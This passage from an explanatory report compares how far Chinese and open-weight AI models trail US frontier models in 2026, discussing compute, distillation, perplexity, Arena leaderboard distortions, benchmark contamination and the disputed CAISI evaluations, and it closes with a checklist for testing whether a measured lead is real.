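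The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it were three times too high, the ratio would still be over 40. Other models from 2025 help to show where the discrepancy comes from. The scores are from Epoch AI's earlier comparison of the United States and China:

| Model | Date | Estimated FLOP | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 |
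| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.1 |

xAI probably used its computing power inefficiently, which would explain much of the gap in computation between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. GPT-5, also an American model, scored 2.6 points higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the estimated computation. Using GPT-5 as the US model reduces the ratio of US to DeepSeek computation from about 130 to 17, while the gap in points grows to between 5 and 6.

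How a developer divides its computation also matters. From Grok 3 to Grok 4, xAI's estimated computation rose by only 43%, but the model's score rose by almost 9 points. xAI seems to have used far more computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B gained 6 points between its April and July versions, although Epoch AI gives the same training computation for both.

DeepSeek and Alibaba may also have had better algorithms for models of this size. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored more than 5 points above gpt-oss-120b with the same estimated computation, although OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it gave away. But algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a factor of 130. If efficiency tripled every year, that factor would represent more than four years of progress, and DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp less than three months after Grok 4.

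Inflated benchmark scores could hide part of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by much more on CAISI's tests than on those DeepSeek chose, so V3.2-Exp might also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even if V3.2-Exp's true score were 3 points lower, Grok 4 would lead it by only 6 points despite using 130 times the computation.

### Distillation

A follower can also save computation by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The follower's training computation then understates the resources needed to develop its model's abilities, because it leaves out what the stronger model's developer used to learn how to produce those answers.

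Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. According to The Decoder, a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI supports this. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading US models with their system-level safeguards off. Anthropic's public service blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. That could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits.

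The argument is plausible but far from conclusive, since a company that put less effort into training for cyberattacks would get the same results. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did much worse on cyber tasks than on mathematics, and it came out before Fable. The cyber lag is not exceptionally long, either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills. It puts open-weight models about 7 months behind at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, a task that no safeguard blocks.

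The timing also limits how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so distillation from the public version could have affected only the last weeks of training. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer, but that would be a different allegation.

DeepSeek has also faced accusations of distillation. In 2025 it denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web training data would include some AI-generated text. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of a small gap is due to distillation. A better test is whether the follower falls further behind after the leader restricts access to its models.

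### Future position and the number of copies

The size of a single training run has become a poor guide to which of two current models is better. Total computing power may be more useful for predicting who will lead later, because companies need chips to try out new ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument in December 2026 and thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

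The history of the US–China gap fits this view. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the ECI frontier was American. But US companies also had more money and an early start, so their lead cannot be attributed to chips alone.

Data on individual companies give less support for using the size of training runs as an indicator. Grok 4 had the largest estimated training run in the table, yet OpenAI's models were the first to reach 150, 155 and 160 points. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of them had advanced the frontier. 10²⁶ FLOP is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

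*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. So the figure doesn't show that large training runs no longer help. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, but finding those algorithms may have taken a lot of computing power.

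Computing power matters more directly for deployment. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model with 22 billion active parameters needs 4.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 20% utilisation, could process about 4,500 tokens a second. If two countries have equally good models and one has eight times as many chips, it can run about eight times as many copies.

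However, a lead in computing power does not keep rivals from reaching a particular capability for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A country with more chips will therefore probably still be able to run more copies of a model after its rivals reach the same level of capability.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

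Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 = 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15.

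*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Perplexity also reduces broad ability to a single number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) took the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

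These differences are hard to convert into months because the rate at which loss falls has changed so much. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model equals 16 months at the earlier rate or about two at the later one. Cotra and colleagues found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed rise in capability.

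#### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 do not show that Anthropic is ahead, because the companies used different data. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p totaling 80 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but the losses would still have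 to be measured on the same text.

Kaplan's figures are more useful for comparing released and unreleased models from the same company. In August, before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's models was more than twice the measured gap between the two companies' released ones, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones.

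#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for limits on AI development. The main problem for measuring capability gaps is that pretraining loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's capability scores disagree about which of these models is best:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
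| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but their capability scores were 130 and 140.5.

Kaplan also warned that developers could make their losses look worse to stay under a limit, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining. This would do them little commercial harm, since customers do not choose a model for its low loss. To lower a capability score, however, a developer would have to make a worse product or lie about the results. A third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier for alignment. This shift would also make loss less informative about the finished models.

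Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models with the same loss can differ in capability. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in how they split text. Together, perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' ECI scores. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, which is about half the yearly progress of the open-weight frontier.

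Perplexity on code gave much the same result as perplexity on web text, which makes OpenAI's choice of code less of a concern. The analysis left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for Ivanov's computer. The relationship may also differ for closed models.

Perplexity can rank two models wrongly even on the text used to measure it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the measure can favour a more confident model over a more accurate one. For example, suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on each of ten yes-or-no questions, and so gets all ten right. A second model gives the right answer 99% on nine questions but 40% on the tenth, which it gets wrong. The second model is less accurate, but its log-perplexity is 0.10 and the first model's is 0.51, where lower is better.

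To compare companies fairly, an outside evaluator would need to test every base model on the same new text and report the loss per character. Anyone can do this for models whose base weights are public. For closed models, OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to host independent evaluators, who could run the test inside the companies and publish the losses next to capability scores for the finished models.

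## Checking whether a measured lead is real

A lead can be much larger than its margin of error and still be false. Confidence intervals account for the error from having a limited number of votes or tasks, but not for the distortion from a developer entering twenty versions of its model or training on the test questions. Such distortions matter most when they favour one side, because if two developers' scores are both 5 points too high, the gap between them is still right. An evaluator therefore has to find out whether a distortion exists and which side it helps.

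### The best of twenty equal models

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, all exactly as good as its rival's only model. It enters all 20 on a site like Arena, waits until each has 1,000 votes, and publishes only the highest rating. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 20 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. The developer will appear to be ahead in 20 out of 21 repetitions, because the rival comes first only if its single rating is the highest of all 21. The false lead will pass a significance test at the 95% level in about one repetition in five, compared with one in forty if each developer had entered one model.

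The error becomes visible as new votes come in. If the published version collects another 3,000 votes, the original 1,000 are only a quarter of the total, and the expected error falls to about 5 points. A rating calculated from the new votes alone does not have this error.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that large companies were testing many private variants on Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles with about 5,800 battles they collected themselves from January to March 2025, and traced anonymous models to their developers by asking the models to identify themselves. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 during the three months. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

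How much a company gains this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. In an earlier version of the simulation, the gain was about 100 points. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible for equally good variants.

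Real variants differ in quality, though. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that picking a version that voters really prefer is not a mistake, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. In tests on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That difference slightly exceeds its margin of error, so some of it was probably real.

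The gain from choosing the version that voters like best may have little to do with capability, and it persists as votes accumulate, although Arena is right that luck disappears. The Llama 4 version that Meta entered is the best-known case. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly. A leaderboard name that differs from the name of the downloadable model is a reason to check whether they are the same model.

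Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first planned to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, but it now labels scores "preliminary" after any anonymous testing before release. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had recommended a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on testing, such as three variants at a time. The policy contains neither, so outsiders still cannot tell how many variants a developer tested to get a published rating.

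### Unequal access to voters' prompts

A developer whose models appear in more battles also learns more about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all battles, while the highest daily share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Developers that serve their own models see every prompt those models receive, while those whose models run on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data from their battles.

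Arena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. These figures are not broken down by country, but leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so unequal access probably helped American companies more.

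To measure what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
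|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on ArenaHard is equivalent to about 200 Elo points, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so the result does not show a 200-point gain on Arena itself. Leading companies' models would probably gain less, because they already handle such prompts well. Still, if a model leads by a wide margin on Arena but not on separate tests of the same skills, its developer may have tuned it to Arena's prompts.

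Old prompts are useful for this tuning because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. An analyst with access to the prompts can remove those with close matches in earlier months and recalculate the gap.

Retiring old models can also distort ratings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. They then simulated four models whose strengths depended on the type of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one type and 20% on the other. When the mix of tasks changed halfway through and D was removed, the final ranking of the four models differed from the ranking when D remained. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. An analyst can check a gap for this problem by recalculating it using only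 battles from a period when both models were active.

### Voters' tastes and false votes

Voters reward length and formatting, but style control can mostly remove that effect. Flattery is harder to count, and none of the four style features in LMSYS's original adjustment measures tone, so a model that praises its users could win extra votes and keep them after the correction. It is unclear how much this affects Arena's ratings, but experts could help show this by judging a sample of the same answers only for correctness. If the leader won 60% of the original votes but only half of the experts' judgments, its lead would mostly reflect taste.

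Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, according to The Decoder. That view is reasonable for a site that helps people choose a chatbot, but a government that wants to know which country has the more capable models needs a different measurement.

Votes can also be dishonest. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated false votes on a copy of 1.7 million real ones rather than on the live site. In the simulations, a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. False votes raised Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, 15 places in one simulation, while about 27,000 new votes that followed the normal pattern raised it one place. Several defences they tried did not fully solve the problem. They had warned Arena in September 2024.

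False votes can change ranks more easily than large gaps, however, especially in the crowded middle of the list. A model with 10,000 honest votes and a 50% win rate would need about 1,260 false wins to gain 39 points, the size of the US lead over China in March 2026. Rigging on that scale should leave traces, such as a sudden rise in one model's win rate from a small group of accounts. Arena can look for such accounts, but outsiders can only check whether the gap is similar across weeks and across samples of the published votes.

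### Contaminated tests and practice for the test

Benchmark scores don't depend on human votes, but they can be inflated if a model saw the questions in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, it scores 68%.

The usual check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's GPT-4o both scored sharply lower on LeetCode programming problems that were too new for them to have seen. This is evidence of contamination in both Chinese and American models.

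There are often few new questions, which makes the check weak. In the example, the expected score would be 60% on 100 new questions against 68% on the old ones, but that 8-point difference would have a margin of error of 11 points. The new questions may also be harder, so it helps to test both competitors on both sets. If the leader falls from 75% to 70% and the follower from 68% to 60%, the extra difficulty explains the 5 points that both lost. The follower's additional 3-point drop suggests contamination, and the lead on new questions is 10 points instead of 7.

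Another option is to build new tests regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) compared models' results on public benchmarks with their results on ArxivRollBench, a test made from scientific papers. By its measure, public benchmarks most overstated the abilities of Alibaba's Qwen series, which is Chinese, and Microsoft's Phi series, which is American. But a model can also do badly on a new test because the format is unfamiliar, so a low score there does not prove that its developer trained on the public questions.

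An evaluator who has no new questions can reword the old ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted scores. If the follower loses 10 points after rewording and the leader loses 2, the follower has probably memorised more of the test.

Outsiders who have only published scores can look for models that do better on one benchmark than their other results predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes one such test, which looks for scores that rise after a benchmark's release without a matching rise elsewhere. This approach needs many models to work well. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicted 34 models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, from their scores on SWE-Bench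 Verified. The 95% prediction interval was 16 points either way, so 5 points of inflation in one model would be too small to detect. If 16 models from one country were all inflated by 5 points, their average would stand out, because averaging 16 independent errors reduces the interval to about 4 points either way.

A developer can train towards a test without contamination, by keeping the questions out of its data but giving the model thousands of similar problems. The model then really can solve that kind of problem and will also do well on new questions in the same format, so an evaluator has to test the same skill in another form. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing bugs, but 34 behind on PortBench, a test of translating whole programs that CAISI keeps private. Practice for the public test would produce this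 pattern, but translating programs may also just be harder for DeepSeek than fixing bugs.

### Open-weight models on public and private tests

The WeirdML benchmark team looked for this pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. They timed when models reached certain scores on each benchmark, which gave about 110 measurements. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. From mid-2024 onwards, the results were nearly the same when the team counted only Chinese models in the open-weight group.

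The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more on public tests, or filter them out of their training data less carefully. The team think this is at least part of the answer. They also suspect that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, because even private tests resemble the tasks that developers train on, but they acknowledge that this is speculation.

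Several other differences between the two sets could contribute. For example, evaluators with private questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, so hosting errors would lengthen the lag mainly on private tests. An evaluator can check for these errors by running the same model through two hosts, or by renting machines and running it directly.

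Some of the "private" sets are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and ARC Prize had to send its semi-private puzzles over the internet to test closed models. If this exposure helped closed models, they reached each score too early, and the lag measured on private sets exaggerates their lead. People usually suspect contamination of making that lead look smaller.

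The private and public benchmarks also test different kinds of task. All three benchmarks that the team classed as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning had the longest lag. Open-weight models may be weaker at reasoning whether or not the questions are secret. The team also judged only three of the nine public benchmarks to have fully independent and comparable results, and some of the others rely heavily on developers' own figures.

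Even so, the lags on public and private benchmarks followed similar trends. Both were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since. A cleaner experiment would be to randomly split a set of new questions, publish one half and keep the other secret. Any later difference between the halves would have to come from publication.

### Selective reporting and the DeepSeek V4 Pro dispute

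Developers choose which results to announce, which can make a model appear to lead even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two equally capable models are tested on 30 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores vary by chance and specialisation with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer publishes only its ten best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 4 points. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* found that most scores for leading models come from the developers and that independent checks follow weeks to months later, so the first reports of a new model's position are especially prone to this problem.

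DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depended on which benchmarks were used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, CAISI found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier rather than two, in a passage that Willison quotes. That is two to five months less than CAISI's estimate. CFR considers DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months.

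The dispute is mainly about which tests to count. CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its overall suite in advance rather than choosing benchmarks by their results. It also included two held-out tests, PortBench and the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, as it later did with the developer's score for GLM-5.2, so DeepSeek probably did not misreport that result.

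Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a secret test for errors, or for tasks that happen to suit American models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the same risk when private companies run evaluations and hide part of the process. CAISI is also part of the US government, and the US is one of the competitors. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady one.

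CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different tests and different scales, which could explain why they disagree about the trend even if neither is biased. CAISI's scale is based on odds, while Artificial Analysis mostly averages percentages.

CAISI's published scores allow a rough check of how much the disputed tests matter:

| Benchmarks included | GPT-5.5's average lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
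| All nine | 14.4 points |
| Without the two that CAISI developed | 8.1 points |
| Without the two held-out tests | 9.0 points |
| Without any of these three | 4.0 points |

PortBench counts as both held-out and developed by CAISI, so the last row leaves out three tests: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond. These three account for most of the lead, which gives the critics some support. But the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-5.5 led by 33 points. CAISI selected the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, but they come from a platform developed by Arizona State University. Government bias would not easily explain all of this. Open-weight models were also 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests in the WeirdML team's comparison, none of which CAISI runs.

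Committing to a test suite in advance stops an evaluator from dropping a test after seeing an unwelcome result, but it does not stop them from choosing areas where one side is already known to be weak. An evaluator who expected Chinese models to do badly at hacking could give hacking a fifth of the weight and still honestly say that they set the weights before seeing the results.

Evaluators could make secret tests easier to trust without publishing them straight away. Before a model's release, they could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When they later retire the test and publish it, outsiders could confirm that the questions are the same. A second institute could also run the test. CAISI and the UK's AISI evaluated Kimi K3 together on ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed, according to The Decoder.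 That answers part of the criticism, though the UK is an American ally and not a neutral party. A joint test with an institute from China or from a country without a leading developer would be more convincing.

### Whether Chinese developers overstate their results more

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compared developers' own scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. In 194 such pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The size of this gap did not differ to a statistically significant degree between American and Chinese developers. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same, is 0.29 on the project's main page and 0.13 on another page by its author, Donahue. Both are above the usual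 cutoff of 0.05.

The result is good evidence against treating only Chinese scores with suspicion, but it does not show that developers in the two countries overstate their scores equally. The published interval implies that individual pairs vary by about 11 points around the average. If half the pairs were American and half Chinese, the difference between the countries would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin would be larger if the split were uneven or if several pairs involved the same model. Chinese developers could therefore overstate by 2 points more than American ones without this analysis detecting it. That would matter little for a 34-point lead on PortBench, but it could change which of two nearly level models appears to be ahead.

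An overstatement of 5 points isn't necessarily dishonest. Developers know the best prompts and settings for their own models and may allow more computation per task. Better elicitation probably accounts for some of the 5 points, and selective reporting or errors may account for the rest.

Mixing independent scores with developers' own can distort the measured lead. For example, the leader might score 70% and the follower 64% in independent tests, while the follower's developer reports 69%. A table that combines the leader's independent score with the follower's self-reported one would show a lead of 1 point instead of 6. Using developers' figures for both would usually be better than mixing the two.

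Donahue also reports that the US lead ranges from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the index, and attributes the lowest figure to leaving out self-reported scores. This explanation is doubtful, because if both countries overstate their scores by about the same amount, leaving out those scores should keep the gap roughly unchanged. The percentages are not comparable anyway, because the indices have different zero points.

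### Checks in order

The quickest checks come first, and a lead that fails one of them may not need the rest.

1. Confirm that each score belongs to a version that customers can use or download, and find out who measured it. Don't compare one developer's own figure with an independent score for its rival.
2. For ratings from votes, wait until the "preliminary" label has gone. Ask how many private variants each developer tested, and treat a lead of 10 or 20 points with caution if nobody will say.
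3. Recalculate the rating gap with style control, with only recent battles, and with only prompts that have checkable answers. A lead that exists only in the general ranking is probably a matter of taste or tuning.
4. Leave out each benchmark in turn, then all the tests that the evaluator built. Report how much the lead changes.
5. Compare the gap on public tests with the gap on private tests of the same skill. If they differ, check the hosting of open-weight models before blaming contamination.
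6. Give both models new or reworded questions, and compare how much each one's score falls.
7. Look for a second evaluator with different interests and different tests. If the two disagree, publish both gaps and the tests behind them, without averaging them into one figure.

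## What the methods showed for countries and developers in 2026

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models between six weeks and ten months behind the leading closed American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?*, by the WeirdML team, reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests.

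The latest figures fall in between. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gave a lag of 93 days for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model performed about as well on simulated cyberattacks as Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June. For cyber skills in general, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a lag of six to seven months in October. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July but reported scores rather than a lag in months.

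| Published | Who measured | What was compared | Unit | Result | Choice that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Stanford HAI | Best US and Chinese models | Arena points | 39 (reported as 2.7%) | Zero of the scale |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Months | about 8 | Which tests count |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Months; ECI points | 4; 8 | Rule for catching up |
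| June | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Months | 3.4 | Tests in the index |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | Months | 6 overall, 4 on cyber | Domain |
| July | AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber | Months | 4–7 | Length of the tasks |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models | Months | 1.2–1.6 or 4.4–5.3 | Artificial Analysis index or ECI |
| July | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 and top US models on exploits | Percentage points | 44 | Use of a single benchmark |
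| October | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber | Months; cyber ECI points | 6–7; 11 | Day of measurement |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Days | 93 | Day of measurement |
| December | Raschka | Best US open-weight model and closed models | Days | 177 | Leaving out Chinese models |
| December | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on cyber | Months | about 4–5 | Choice of exercises |
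| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | Months | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | Privacy of the tests |

### GLM-5.2 on five sets of tests

Three evaluators compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models within about a month of its release on 16 June. The model and its release date were the same each time, so the differences between the evaluators' results must come from the tests or the calculations.

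| Tests | American model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

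AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, each testing one cyber skill. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest level has only eight tasks. AISI also tested the models on ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it ended up about even with the older Opus 4.5.

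The longer lag on the cyber ranges suggests that open-weight models are weaker at long tasks than at short ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges, and it cannot tell whether models stall from a lack of cyber skill or from trouble following a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro did even worse on "The Last Ones", falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cyber skills. Its lag there was therefore more than seven months, which is longer than AISI's headline estimate.

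CAISI's results also vary widely by test. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 36 percentage points on PortBench, 31 on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 19 on ExploitBench. On the other six benchmarks it led by 1 to 6 points. The three tests with large gaps are the ones on which GLM-5.2 scored below 50%, which left GPT-5.5 the most room to score higher. Keeping a test private cannot fully explain the large gaps, because PortBench is private but the other two, both cyber tests, are public.

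Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks at similar token use. But GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.8 on both of CAISI's software tests, with 42% against 61% on PortBench and 75% against 87% on SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI's overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May to six for GLM-5.2 in July, but this is weak evidence that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 was only slightly better on the eight benchmarks used for both models, averaging 76.8% to DeepSeek's 75.3%. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer. The July scale also leaves out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, so DeepSeek might come out closer to the frontier on that scale.

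### Kimi K3 on different indices

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July with results on 35 benchmarks. In those results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and that none tested cyber skills or long documents.

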